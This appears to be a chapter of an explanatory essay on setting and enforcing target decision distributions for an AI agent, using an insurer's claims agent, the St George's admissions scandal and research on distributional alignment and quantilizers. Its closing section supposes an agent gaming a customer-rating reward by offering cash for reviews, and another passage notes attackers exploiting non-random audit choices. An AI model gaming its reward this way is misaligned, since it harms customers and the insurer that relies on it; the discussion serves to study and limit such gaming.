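where x is a question, y an answer and g the chosen group of people, and M and H stand for the model and the humans. In their example, the question is whether a city should expand its car-free streets. If 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want one with exemptions and 20% want no change, the model should give these answers in the same proportions.

The estimate comes from a survey. Some groups answer surveys more often than others, so researchers usually weight the responses. *Mind the Gap* (2026) does this when comparing models with Asian public opinion. Language models don't automatically reproduce such distributions, and the training that makes them helpful can make the match worse. Sorensen and colleagues compared several models with survey answers from the United States, using a distance based on Jensen-Shannon divergence. For one version of Google's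 Gemma, the distance rose from 0.36 before this training to 0.52 after it.

Matching a population makes sense when the aim is to represent it, for instance when testing a survey before sending it to real people. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) notes that opinion questions have no single correct answer, so the distribution of answers is what matters.

Matching the distribution of people's answers makes much less sense when a question has a right answer. Suppose a customer asks whether an insurance policy covers flood damage. It doesn't, but only 70% of people who read the policy understand that. An agent that matches these readers gives the wrong answer 30% of the time, while one that always gives their most common answer is always right. Sorensen and colleagues separate *correct* answers, which someone can verify conclusively or on which an overwhelming majority agrees, from *reasonable* ones, which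 have some evidence or substantial support behind them. Distributional pluralism is a plausible goal only for reasonable answers.

Even on questions of opinion, an agent that makes decisions differs from a model that reports views. If 60% of the public thinks an insurer should pay claims filed a week late, an agent that matches public opinion pays 60% of them and refuses the rest, even if they are otherwise identical. Hardly anyone would favor deciding claims by lottery in this way. Sorensen and colleagues themselves say that this kind of pluralism may be undesirable in customer support and wherever a model's behavior needs tight control.

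The wording of the survey also matters. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) distinguishes a *descriptive norm*, what people do, from an *injunctive norm*, what they approve of. Someone may believe people should report a friend's fraud and still expect most to keep quiet. A survey about what is right is better evidence for a target than a survey about habits, but it still only records what people approve of.

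Using a survey to set the target assumes that the people surveyed are entitled to settle the question, each with the weight the survey gives them. That requires specifying the population, which *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) finds alignment research often defines poorly. The choice matters because a model can match a population as a whole while misrepresenting the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, with 80% of one and 20% of the other in favor of an option. A model that swaps the two figures still matches the overall 50% exactly. Proportional representation also gives harmful opinions a share of the target distribution. Sorensen and colleagues suggest limiting the model to reasonable answers, but then someone has to judge what is reasonable, which the survey was supposed to avoid.

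### Earlier versions and official shares

An earlier version of the agent is the most convenient source, because the insurer can run that version on any number of claims and count the results. This assumes that someone validated the old version for the qualities that matter now, on claims like today's. Validation means comparing the agent with something else, perhaps a panel or a set of known answers, so the target is only as good as that comparison. Improvements over the old version, such as catching more fraud, also count as errors.

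If the agent runs on a commercial model, its early behavior also reflects the vendor's choices. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, uses a model's recommendations for neutrally described situations as the baseline. He compared a model before and after the vendor's alignment training and found that the training changed which stakeholders its recommendations favored. The training also made the model less likely to change a recommendation when circumstances justified it. An insurer that checks only whether payouts are accurate could approve this baseline without noticing which stakeholders it favors.

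Alignment training also affects how well a model predicts human decisions. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 models before and after alignment training on more than 10,000 human decisions in games such as bargaining and negotiation. In games with several rounds, where people retaliate and return favors, the earlier versions predicted human choices better by a ratio of nearly 10 to 1. The aligned versions did better on one-shot textbook games, where people are more likely to choose as theory recommends. Two versions of the same model can therefore give quite different baselines, and a designer has to decide which kind of behavior the agent should have.

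Finally, a policymaker can set the shares. This requires no estimation, but it assumes that the policymaker has the authority to set them. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, asks who has the right to choose the principles for AI and on what basis, and the same question applies to percentages. A policymaker with that authority can still set the wrong shares. Kim and colleagues recall that delegates to Pennsylvania's constitutional convention of 1837 voted 77 to 45 to deny Black men the vote.

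A policymaker's authority is the most convincing basis for a target share when the share itself is the policy. If an insurer wants to audit 5% of claims at random, there is no independent correct rate to compare that figure with. An approval rate is different because claims can be valid or invalid. If the insurer sets the rate at 75% to meet a budget and 78% of the month's 10,000 claims turn out to be valid, an agent that approves exactly 75% has to refuse at least 300 valid claims. A policymaker may still have other reasons to fix a share. For example, the economic theory of quotas studies how doing so can remove an agent's incentive to misreport cases.

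### Observed behavior or stated principles

Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, divide alignment methods by where their targets come from. They describe alignment in general as adjusting a model with a function of the form

‖f(θ) − g(ω)‖

Here θ is the model's parameters and ω is the target. The functions f and g translate them into a common form so that we can measure the distance between them. The alignment is *empirical* if ω is observed human behavior and *prescriptive* if ω comes from principles stated in advance. Records and surveys of what people do are clearly empirical sources. An insurer could build a prescriptive target by writing down when a claim is valid, applying that definition to a sample of claims and counting the approvals.

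Rodemann and colleagues favor the prescriptive kind, at least for anything built into a model before it goes into use. They list statistical biases in observed behavior and argue that people are better at stating good principles than at following them. For example, nearly everyone agrees that a person who prefers x to y and y to z should prefer x to z, but in experiments with many options, people often violate this principle, apparently because they lose track. An AI that copied their choices would reproduce these mistakes. Stated principles are also easier to inspect than preferences learned from data, which are stored in a model's parameters.

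Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no method of combining people's preference rankings into a collective one can meet a few modest conditions for every possible set of rankings. Rodemann and colleagues suggest that a prescriptive approach can avoid this problem by drawing on considerations other than the rankings.

Their experimental evidence comes from comparing two ways of generating text from the same small language model. The first method scored higher, 87.2 to 82.8, on a metric of how closely the distribution of generated text matched that of human writing. The second scored higher, 89.7 to 82.2, on a metric of coherence and variety, and human judges found its text more coherent in 66% of comparisons. People therefore preferred the text that was further from the human distribution. This result is a useful warning against treating a match as proof of quality, but it is awkward evidence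 against empirical alignment, because it relies on observed human preferences to decide which text was better.

The principles also leave a lot undecided. The rule about x, y and z excludes inconsistent rankings but doesn't determine which consistent ranking is right, and an insurer can't use it to choose between approving 75% of claims and approving 60%. In one procedure that Rodemann and colleagues recommend, people compare pairs of options, and the comparisons that follow logically are filled in. This keeps the ranking consistent, but its content still comes from people's answers. The researchers concede that observed preferences can produce smaller and cheaper models that perform well, and they call for a middle ground.

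Principles need interpretation as well. Spizzirri argues that "be helpful and harmless" states a conflict without resolving it, because someone still has to decide which comes first in each case. An insurer that tells its agent to pay valid claims promptly and investigate suspicious ones has the same problem when a water damage claim is probably valid but slightly odd. To turn the two instructions into a target approval rate, the insurer would need examiners to decide a sample of such claims, so the target would again depend on their judgment.

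Records can also contain what experienced examiners know but can't write down as a principle. *Helling v. Carey* (1974), a malpractice case that Moffett and Moore describe, shows what can happen when a principle overrides custom. A patient lost her sight to glaucoma. Her ophthalmologist had followed the customary practice of not testing patients under 40, among whom about one in 25,000 had the disease. The Supreme Court of Washington State found him liable because the test was cheap and harmless. Doctors began testing far more widely, and later studies found higher costs but no improvement in patients' health. The state legislature responded to the ruling with a law that tied the standard back to the skill and care of others in the profession.

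## How past human bias enters the target

Records of past decisions contain the deciders' prejudices as well as their expertise. The classic case is St George's Hospital Medical School in London, which in the 1980s used a program to choose which applicants to interview. The program imitated the school's own selectors very accurately, including their prejudices, and a public inquiry found the school guilty of discrimination.

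### The admissions program at St George's

Geoffrey Franglen was the school's vice-dean and one of its selectors. IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* describes how he studied the way he and his colleagues chose applicants and, in the 1970s, began writing a program to do the same. He mainly wanted to save time, because reading applications was slow, but he also hoped a program would remove inconsistencies between selectors. The school rejected about three-quarters of applicants on the written form alone, then offered places to about 70% of those it interviewed.

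He kept adjusting the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90% to 95% correlation with the selectors' gradings, as Lowry and Macpherson (1988) reported in *A Blot on the Profession*, an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*. By 1982 the program did all the initial screening. The application form didn't ask about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. A non-European name could count 15 points against an applicant, and being a woman counted three points against her on average.

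Collier (2020), in *a racist episode a necessary reminder*, recalls how he discovered this as a lecturer at the school. In November 1986 he passed an office where an administrator was entering applications. Collier asked him to enter one applicant as male and Caucasian, and the program gave a score of 19. When he entered the same applicant as female and non-Caucasian, the score was 37. High scores were bad, and the administrator explained that the school would interview the applicant with a score of 19 but reject the same applicant with a score of 37. The 18-point difference equals the two penalties added together.

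Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that dealt with breaches of Britain's Race Relations Act. The commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their race or sex. The commission chose not to issue the formal notice that the law allowed, and the school offered places to three people it had rejected.

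St George's nevertheless had a better record than most London medical schools. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. Lowry and Macpherson found this "more worrying than reassuring" because of what it suggested about the other schools. If St George's had checked its intake against theirs, it would have found no reason for concern.

### Why close agreement was the fault

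The school's administrators took the 90% to 95% agreement as proof that the program could replace the selectors. But comparing the program with the selectors could reveal only their differences, not the bias on race and sex that they shared. *How Machines Learn to Discriminate* (Barocas, 2019) makes the general point that a biased model appears to perform well when biased decisions serve as the correct answers.

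A fairer program would have done worse on the school's test. Suppose the program matched the selectors on 95% of decisions, and the selectors denied 60 of 2,000 applicants an interview because of prejudice. Interviewing those 60 would lower the agreement by up to three percentage points. Keeping the number of interviews the same would mean rejecting 60 others, which could lower it by three more. The fair program could then have scored as low as 89%, compared with 95% for the biased one.

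The AI Incident Database's *Incident 43* classifies the case as a failure of specification, meaning that the system's behavior didn't match the true intentions of the people responsible for it. That is fair if the school wanted to select on merit, but the program did meet the specification Franglen had set, which was to reproduce the selectors' judgments. When colleagues questioned the program's use of names and birthplaces, he assured them that the rules came from data on earlier admissions and would make little difference, but the rules were flawed precisely because they came from that data.

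### Bias and noise

Franglen's program probably made selection more consistent. Variation among people who should reach the same decision is *noise*, while a shared tendency to err in the same direction is *bias*. Suppose the right approval rate for complex claims is 35%, and four of the insurer's examiners with similar caseloads approve 25%, 30%, 40% and 45%. They are noisy, but their average is right. If they instead approve 24%, 25%, 25% and 26%, they are consistent, but their average is ten points too low. A target approval rate is an average over examiners, so it removes the differences between them but keeps all of their shared bias.

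People the bias disadvantages can end up worse off than before. Before the program, an applicant with a non-European name might have had a selector who ignored names. After 1982, every such applicant faced the same scoring rules. This could also happen across an economy. *Monocultural Biases* (2026), a study of language models as recruiters, notes that discrimination by human recruiters varied greatly from firm to firm. If most firms adopt models with the same biases, the people those models reject will have few other places to apply.

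Noise can also distort a target. Mistakes don't cancel out when examiners are simply wrong equally often about valid and invalid claims. Suppose 75% of claims are valid and tired examiners misjudge 10% of each kind. The approval rate is then

0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.70

The records show a 70% approval rate instead of 75%, although no examiner was inclined to deny claims. Valid claims outnumber invalid ones, so the same error rate on both produces more wrongful denials than wrongful approvals.

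### What a biased target requires

Suppose 800 of the insurer's 2,000 complex claims each month come from one district, and the right approval rate there is 35%, as it is elsewhere. For years, examiners have approved only 25% of the district's complex claims. Their records therefore show 200 approvals from the district and 420 from everywhere else, for a total of 620 out of 2,000. The table shows what happens if the insurer computes its targets from these records and accepts a tolerance of 0.02.

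| Claims covered by the target | Right approval rate | Target from the records | Would a correct agent pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 75% | 74.2% | Yes |
| All complex claims | 35% | 31% | No |
| Complex claims from the district | 35% | 25% | No |
| Complex claims from elsewhere | 35% | 35% | Yes |

The bias hardly changes the overall target, so a correct agent meets it and nobody notices the bias. A conditional target is normally better at catching an agent's mistakes, but here it makes the agent repeat the examiners' mistakes more exactly. The agent has to deny at least 80 valid claims a month to hit 25% in the district. It also has to deny at least 80 to hit 31% for complex claims in general, but those denials can fall on any customer. If it spreads them evenly, 48 will fall on customers the examiners had treated correctly.

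The insurer might try to prevent this by deleting the district from its files before training the agent. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) tested a similar precaution. They took 1,112 applications to a master's program in public policy and treated the admissions officers' scores as correct. Then they added a known bias by raising men's scores by b points on average and lowering women's by the same amount. A language model converted each applicant's résumé, essays, letters and transcripts into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents a text's content. They then trained a simple statistical model to predict the biased scores from the embeddings and some other data, leaving out gender.

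To measure the bias the model had learned, they rewrote each application in a male and a female version, changing names, pronouns and similar cues, and compared the predicted scores. They showed that the average difference should be

bias = bias₀ + 2b × g

Here bias₀ is the difference a model would show if trained on the original scores, and 2b is the gap the researchers added between men and women. The factor g is how much the rewriting changes the estimated probability that the applicant is male. If the embeddings contained no information about gender, g would be zero and the model would reproduce none of the added gap. The researchers measured g at 0.91, so the model reproduced about 91% of the gap, or about 1.8 of the 2 points added when b is 1.

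A model given the embeddings of one man and one woman could tell which was which 99.6% of the time. St George's needed a rule to infer race from surnames, but a model trained on embeddings can learn such a connection without anyone writing a rule. Because the researchers added the bias themselves, the experiment shows how a model inherits bias but not how biased real admissions officers are.

### When the decisions were fair but the records are not

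Even fair decisions can produce a biased agent if the records omit something the people who made them knew. Suppose examiners correctly denied claims from a few repair shops that inflated their bills, but the records don't name the shop. If most of those shops are in one district, an agent that learns from the records may deny claims from that district in general.

Isley and colleagues found a possible example in their own data. The model they trained on the original scores favored the female version of an application by 0.64 points, with a margin of error of 0.56. Models with more information about applicants' past performance showed almost no such bias, so the first model had probably used gender as a substitute for the missing information. They suggest that missing information may also explain why Amazon's experimental hiring tool penalized résumés containing the word "women's". Most people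 blamed prejudice in Amazon's past hiring, but the two causes can be hard to tell apart.

Records can also leave out whole cases. Suppose specialists settle most complex claims on a separate system, so complex claims make up only 5% of the decisions in the main records, when their true share is 20%. The approval rate in the records is then 0.95 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.35, or 82.5%, even if every decision was right. Developers often can't check for such gaps. *Rejected Dialects* (2025), a study of reward models (systems trained on human judgments to score a language model's answers), notes that there is little public information about who made those judgments.

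The insurer may also discover later that an approved claim was fraudulent, but it rarely finds out that a denied claim was valid. In the example, all 200 approved claims from the district could prove valid, making the examiners look very accurate, without the insurer learning that 80 of the 600 claims they denied each month were also valid.

A court can observe whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases that person. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses this example to explain what researchers call the problem of *selective labels*. The same problem affects lending. Researchers who tested lending algorithms only on approved applicants got a misleading picture of how accurate and fair the algorithms were for applicants in general.

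Finally, an agent's decisions can become part of the next baseline. Suppose the agent approves 24% of the district's complex claims against a target of 25%, which is within the tolerance, and the insurer makes 24% next year's target. If the agent falls one point short every year, the approval rate will fall to 20% after five years, even though the agent passes every annual check. People also respond to the decisions. Rodemann and colleagues call this reflexivity and warn that it can invalidate conclusions drawn from earlier behavior. Customers in the district might stop submitting claims they expect the insurer to deny, which would change the next set of records.

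Human reviewers may not break this cycle. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes hiring experiments in which people working with a moderately biased AI system followed its racial preferences almost exactly. An AI system's preferences can also be stronger than those in its training data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that models trained on people's choices between answers often relied on superficial features more heavily than people did.

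An agent can also add biases that differ from those of the people it replaces. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 language models on pairs of résumés with names typical of Black or White Americans. The one model from 2023 favored White applicants by 2.12 percentage points, in line with field experiments on human employers, but the bias reversed across later generations of models. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) compared models before and after alignment training and found that the training made them much more sensitive to applicants' identity. If an insurer used such an agent's decisions as its next baseline, the baseline would therefore contain both its examiners' biases and the model's.

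Collecting more records solves few of these problems. Over two years, the insurer would have 19,200 decisions on complex claims from the district, enough to estimate the approval rate at 25% with a margin of error of about 0.6 points. Ten times as many would reduce the margin to 0.2 points, but the estimate would still be 25%. Rodemann and colleagues point out that larger data sets reduce only random sampling error, not biases from poor coverage, nonresponse and omitted variables. When the agent's own decisions feed back into the records, more data can make the problems worse, because a growing share of it comes from the agent.

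### Why every remedy needs an outside standard

Telling the agent that the records are biased is a weak safeguard. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) gave two language models research summaries on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. The summaries described this as a bias, yet the more loss aversion a summary reported, the more the models showed in their own choices. The researchers had told the models to answer using only the information provided, which may have encouraged copying, and both models are now old. But even an agent that took the warning seriously wouldn't know how far to correct its decisions.

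Statisticians often correct unrepresentative records by *reweighting*, which means counting some records more heavily than others. In the example with too few complex claims, the insurer can give those claims more weight until they make up 20% of the total, and the approval rate returns to 75%. This requires knowing the true share of complex claims, which the insurer can get by counting incoming claims.

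Reweighting biased decisions is harder. To raise the district's approval rate from 25% to 35%, the insurer would have to count each approval about 1.62 times as heavily as a denial. But it can calculate that factor only if it already knows that 35% is the correct rate. Isley and colleagues note that reweighting methods for this kind of bias require strong assumptions about how the bias arose.

The insurer could instead change the district's target by hand, perhaps to the 35% it uses for everyone else. This assumes that the same share of claims is valid in the district as elsewhere. If the district has older pipes and 40% of its water damage claims are valid, a target of 35% still leaves 40 valid claims unpaid each month. If only 30% are valid, the agent has to pay 40 invalid ones to meet the target. Barocas and Selbst write in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016) that there is often no obvious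 way to adjust data that result from past intentional discrimination. They add that correcting a system's results afterward is legally and politically contentious. Correcting the total may not resolve the legal problem either, since the US Supreme Court held in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) that a balanced final result does not excuse a discriminatory step in the process.

Later outcomes could supply the missing standard, but because of selective labels, the insurer lacks them where it needs them most. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) notes that the existing methods for filling in such outcomes all depend on assumptions nobody can verify. Investigating a random sample of denied claims is more reliable. If the insurer reopened 400 denied complex claims from the district, it should find about 13% of them valid, give or take three points. This works only if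 the investigators don't share the original examiners' bias.

The outcome also has to measure the right thing. Isley and colleagues cite an algorithm that predicted patients' future health spending as a stand-in for their medical needs. White patients spend more on average than equally sick Black patients, so even perfect predictions of spending would understate Black patients' needs.

Their own remedy is to have experts write hundreds of relevant criteria, covering coursework, grades, work experience and similar matters. A language model scores each application on these criteria, and the final prediction uses those scores instead of the embeddings. In their tests, this reduced the disparity between men and women and improved the quality of the admitted group. The method still learns from the biased human scores, but the criteria limit what it can learn from them. The criteria are the outside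 standard, and their quality depends on the experts who choose them. In Rodemann and colleagues' terms, such a remedy adds a prescriptive element to an empirical target.

### What a written target makes visible

A serious argument for writing the target down, even when it is biased, is that people can then measure the bias. IEEE Spectrum reports that discrimination was widespread in British universities at the time, and that St George's was caught only because it had put its discrimination into a program. The scoring rules gave the commission concrete evidence. Collier could see how the program treated race and sex from just two entries on a screen. No one could have run the same test on a human selector, who would have remembered the first answer and could have explained away the second. Kleinberg et al., in *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms*, add that suitable regulation can reveal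 exactly when people overrode an algorithm.

However, this visibility did not help the applicants quickly. A senior committee had reviewed the program before the school formally adopted it and, according to Collier, saw nothing wrong. In 1984, the administrator who would later show Collier the program warned his own manager about it, and the manager told him to keep the matter confidential. Over four years, the program denied interviews to as many as 240 people. The commission criticized both the staff who did not know what the program contained and those who knew but failed to report it.

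A target percentage also reveals less than the program's scoring rules did. An overall target of 74.2% doesn't show that anything is wrong in one district. If the insurer publishes separate rates of 25% and 35%, the gap is obvious, but someone still has to find out whether the claims differ or the examiners were unfair. Collier's test can help show whether an agent is biased, even if it is a language model with no list of penalties to read. The insurer can submit the same claim twice with different addresses, compare the decisions, and repeat this thousands of times. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* used 24,024 paired job postings for each model.

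Organizations may prefer not to collect the information needed to measure the gap in approval rates. The commission recommended adding a question about racial origin to the university application form, because a medical school's share of non-European students means little without the share among its applicants. Lowry and Macpherson found it ironic that protecting minorities required identifying them. But an insurer that doesn't record where its customers live can't discover that it approves only 25% of the district's complex claims.

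## Making an agent follow a target distribution or stay near one

After choosing a target distribution, an insurer still has to make its agent follow it. Instructing the agent to "approve about 75% of claims" is unlikely to work, because an agent that handles each claim in a separate session can't see how many it has already approved. Language models are also bad at choosing randomly between options with stated probabilities. Training them to match a distribution works better, but it can damage other abilities. If the insurer wants its agent to do better than its examiners, it has to give the agent a score to improve and limit how much the agent's behavior may differ from theirs.

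### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

Models can often describe a distribution without being able to sample from it. For example, a model may write "A: 70%, B: 30%" but fail to answer A in about 70 of 100 separate runs and B in the rest.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, by giving it each target distribution in 200 separate calls. For every target, the model gave the same answer at least 98% of the time. One target was a 50/50 split between two options, with zero probability for three others. The model obeyed the zero probabilities as a rule and never chose those three options, but it ignored the 50/50 split and chose the same one of the remaining two almost every time. When the target changed from 70% A and 30% B to the reverse, the model's answer changed from A to B, so the percentages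 affected only which single answer it gave.

If an agent treated claims this way and couldn't tell them apart, it would approve all 10,000 under a 75% target. If it could tell simple claims from complex ones and had the conditional target of 85% for simple claims and 35% for complex ones, it would approve every simple claim and deny every complex one, for an overall approval rate of 80%.

An agent that approves claims on their merits doesn't need random choices to reach an 85% approval rate, so the inability to sample matters most when the policy itself requires random choices. An agent told to audit each claim with a probability of 5% might audit none, and fraudsters could learn to rely on that. In a test reported in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), attackers succeeded 96.6% and 99.9% of the time when language models made the choices, whereas properly random choices would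 have limited them to 75%.

Adjusting the model's settings doesn't solve the problem. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, picking each at random according to the probabilities it computes. A setting called *temperature* makes these probabilities more or less even, but it can't change which token is most likely, and no single temperature gives the right proportions for every target. Actions also rarely correspond to single tokens. "Move left" and "move right" begin with the same token, as *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* points out, so there may be no single probability to adjust.

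*String Seed of Thought* (2025) instead prompts the model to write a random string before it reasons about its answer. For random audits, an insurer can more simply use a few lines of ordinary code to draw random numbers and select the claims for the agent to audit.

The gap between description and behavior also appears on questions of opinion. *Speak vs. Know* asked three models to predict how people in particular countries answer the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. Each model wrote out a percentage for each option, and the researchers also measured the probabilities it assigned to the options when it had to pick one. The two methods gave different most likely answers on 37% of the questions.

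The written percentages were closer to the real survey results than the models' own choices were, mainly because they were more spread out. On a scale from 0 (everyone gives the same answer) to 1 (all answers are equally common), the human answers averaged 0.77, the written percentages 0.83 to 0.87, and the models' own choices only 0.17 to 0.51. But an evenly spread guess scores well wherever opinion is evenly split. Mongolians' answers were nearly uniform, so one model's written percentages matched Mongolia second best out of 66 countries and regions, even though its training data contained almost no Mongolian text.

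*Speak vs. Know* proposes a weighted average of the two distributions. Over six models and three surveys, this raised agreement with the model's own most likely answer from 71.6% to 95.6%, but it also raised the total variation distance from the human answers from 0.288 to 0.338. The average describes the model more accurately but doesn't change how it behaves. Even the smaller distance is more than ten times the insurer's tolerance of 0.02. The insurer therefore learns little about the share of claims its agent will approve by asking the agent.

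### Training a model to match

Training a language model to follow instructions and give helpful answers can worsen its match with human opinion. Developers usually do this after pretraining the model to predict the next token in huge amounts of text. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared three models of 8 to 14 billion parameters before and after this further training, on seven datasets that consisted mainly of human opinions and ratings. The instruction-tuned version was further from the target distribution in 20 of 21 comparisons. Its average Jensen-Shannon divergence was 0.228, against 0.083 for the pretrained version.

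Their remedy starts again from the pretrained model and replaces the usual second stage. They collected more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including surveys, ratings and draws from numerical distributions. Each training text contains a description of a task followed by many answers in random order, and the model learns to predict only the answers. The *loss*, which training tries to reduce, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual answer. If 70% of people answer A and the model gives A a probability p, the average loss is

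−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p)

The loss is lowest when p is 0.7, where it equals 0.61. A model that gave A a probability of 0.99 would have a loss of 1.39, because its loss would be very high for the 30% of people who answered B. The researchers went through the data only once, since a model that sees the same answers repeatedly may memorize them.

The new models matched the target better than the pretrained ones in 10 of the 21 comparisons, about equally well in 10 and worse in one. Their average divergence was 0.069, a small gain over pretraining, but pretrained models are hard to use because they put only about half of their probability on valid answers, compared with more than 90% for the new models. The largest improvements came on a task about random draws from an urn, where the divergence of Google's Gemma model fell from 0.071 to 0.021. Of the seven tasks, this one is probably the closest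 to following a stated distribution.

The new models were generally worse than the instruction-tuned ones at tasks with one correct answer, and they often ignored precise requirements such as "in five words". Sorensen and colleagues suggest that following instructions and matching a distribution may conflict so much that developers will need a separate model for each. This would be a serious problem for an insurer, whose agent has to follow detailed instructions about each claim and also produce the right share of each decision.

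Another question is whether a model that has learned some distributions will match others. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a small Meta model with one billion parameters on about 1,500 American survey questions, keeping 15% of the questions aside for testing. Jo measured the match with Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far apart two answers are, so confusing "top priority" with "should not be done" counts for more than confusing it with "important".

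| Method | Mean distance from human answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.22 |
| One temperature for all questions | 0.17 |
| Best temperature for each question | 0.11 |
| Trained model, questions it had seen | 0.12 |
| Trained model, new questions | 0.13 |

Choosing the best temperature for each question worked slightly better than training, but it requires knowing the human answers in advance. The trained model did nearly as well on questions it had never seen.

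Training on one topic also helped with others. Jo trained separate models on eight topics, such as religion, technology and the environment, and tested each on the rest. Predictions improved for nearly every combination of topics, and most when the topics were related. For example, training on questions about politics or COVID made the model much better at predicting trust in institutions. This is encouraging for an insurer with good records for only some kinds of claims, although survey topics may be more closely connected than theft and water damage.

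The results were weaker when the model had to think of its own answers. Jo used questions from the game show *Family Feud*, such as "name something people read", where 49 of 100 people said magazines and 43 said newspapers. Training reduced the average total variation on new questions by only 0.07, to 0.67.

The training also had side effects that would have been hard to predict. The model trained on surveys became worse at a standard test of general knowledge, while the one trained on *Family Feud* became better. But the *Family Feud* model left about one in three of its short stories unfinished and told jokes without punchlines, such as "Why did the scarecrow win an award?" Jo suspects it had learned to stop early because all the answers in its training data were short. The experiment used a single, very small model, and larger ones may be more robust. Still, a developer who trains an agent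 to match approval rates should also check how well it writes the letters that explain its decisions.

### Matching the shares but not how they fit together

A model can give every answer at the right rate and still combine the answers wrongly. Williams, Weeber and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) with 193 questions from the World Values Survey. To make a small model answer like a particular group, such as Germans, women or conservatives, they either described the group in the prompt or used a version of the model that earlier researchers had fine-tuned on posts from online forums where members of that group answer questions. They collected 500 answers to each question for each of ten groups.

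The fine-tuned models came closer to the real shares of answers for eight of the ten groups, but they were worse than the prompted models at reproducing which answers went together. In the real survey, groups that give high answers to one question tend to give high answers to certain others. Williams and colleagues calculated the correlation for every pair of questions that had ordered answers, then compared the models' correlations with the humans'. A score of 1 would mean that the models reproduced the human pattern perfectly. Two random halves of the human data scored 0.999 against each other, while the fine-tuned models scored 0.09 and the prompted ones 0.158. When the researchers combined the questions into 12 broad topics, the fine-tuned models fell to −0.018, which is no better than chance, and the prompted ones rose to 0.24.

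The method that matched the shares better was therefore worse at matching the correlations between them, and neither method matched the correlations well. Williams and colleagues think this may be because each group had its own fine-tuned model, so the ten models could diverge from one another. The correlations come from the average answers of only ten groups, so we can't tell from them whether the models would combine answers the way individual people do. The study also used only one small base model.

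The same problem could arise with an agent that makes several decisions about each claim. Examiners might deny 25% of claims and refer 10% to the fraud team, denying every claim they refer. An agent could match both rates exactly while choosing its referrals without regard to its denials. It would then approve 750 of the 1,000 claims it refers each month, and the insurer would pay customers the agent had just reported for suspected fraud. To prevent this, the insurer needs a target for how often each combination of the two decisions should occur.

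### Choosing from the better part of a base policy

Matching the examiners won't make an agent better than they are, so the insurer might reward its agent for high customer ratings. The agent could then raise ratings in a way nobody wanted, such as offering customers cash for a good review. Examiners might do this in one claim out of 10,000, but if it is the most effective way to get a high rating, an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action will do it every time.

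Quantilizers, which Demski and Garrabrant found appealing, reduce this risk. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) developed them in a 2016 paper, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes her results. A quantilizer starts from a base policy π₀, which gives the probability of each action in a given case. It ranks the actions by expected score and keeps the best ones until their probabilities under π₀ add up to a chosen fraction q. Then it picks one of these at random, weighted by those probabilities.

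Leaving aside ties at the cutoff, the agent's policy is π(a) = π₀(a)/q for the actions it keeps and zero for the rest. No action can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as before. Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative, including one that nobody has thought of. The agent's expected cost is

Σₐ π(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σₐ π₀(a) c(a)

The sum on the right is the base policy's expected cost, so the agent's expected cost is at most 1/q times that. With q = 0.01, the agent offers cash in at most 1 claim in 100. This worst case occurs when all the cash offers are among the top 1% of actions, where they make up 0.0001/0.01, or one hundredth, of the probability. Over 10,000 claims, the insurer should then expect 100 cash offers, compared with one from the examiners and 10,000 from an agent that always offers cash.

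No other method with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score. If a policy made any action more than 1/q times as likely as the base policy does, and all the hidden cost lay in that action, the policy would exceed the bound. The probability of each action a can therefore be at most π₀(a)/q. The best expected score under that limit comes from giving the highest-scoring actions as much probability as it allows.

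The guarantee weakens when harm depends on several decisions together. Suppose two payments are harmless separately but together pay the same fraudster twice. If the agent uses q = 0.1 for each decision, each payment can become ten times as likely, so the combination can become 100 times as likely. A harm that requires ten decisions can become ten billion times as likely. Costs that simply add up from claim to claim don't have this problem. The agent could instead rank whole months of decisions and choose from the best tenth. This limits the increase to a factor of ten again, but the agent could then improve each decision only slightly.

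The 2019 essay *when to use quantilization* splits the value of an action into the score U, which the designer wrote down, and a hidden part I, which the designer left out. If the hidden part can only reduce value, and reduces it by k on average under the base policy, the agent's expected value is at least its expected score minus k/q. Suppose examiners' mistakes cost the insurer an average of $2 per claim in ways the score doesn't measure. With q = 0.1, these unmeasured losses could average up to $20 per claim under the agent. That is up to $18 more than under the examiners, so the insurer can be sure of an improvement only if the average score rises by more than $18 per claim. If no value of q achieves a large enough rise, the insurer should imitate the examiners.

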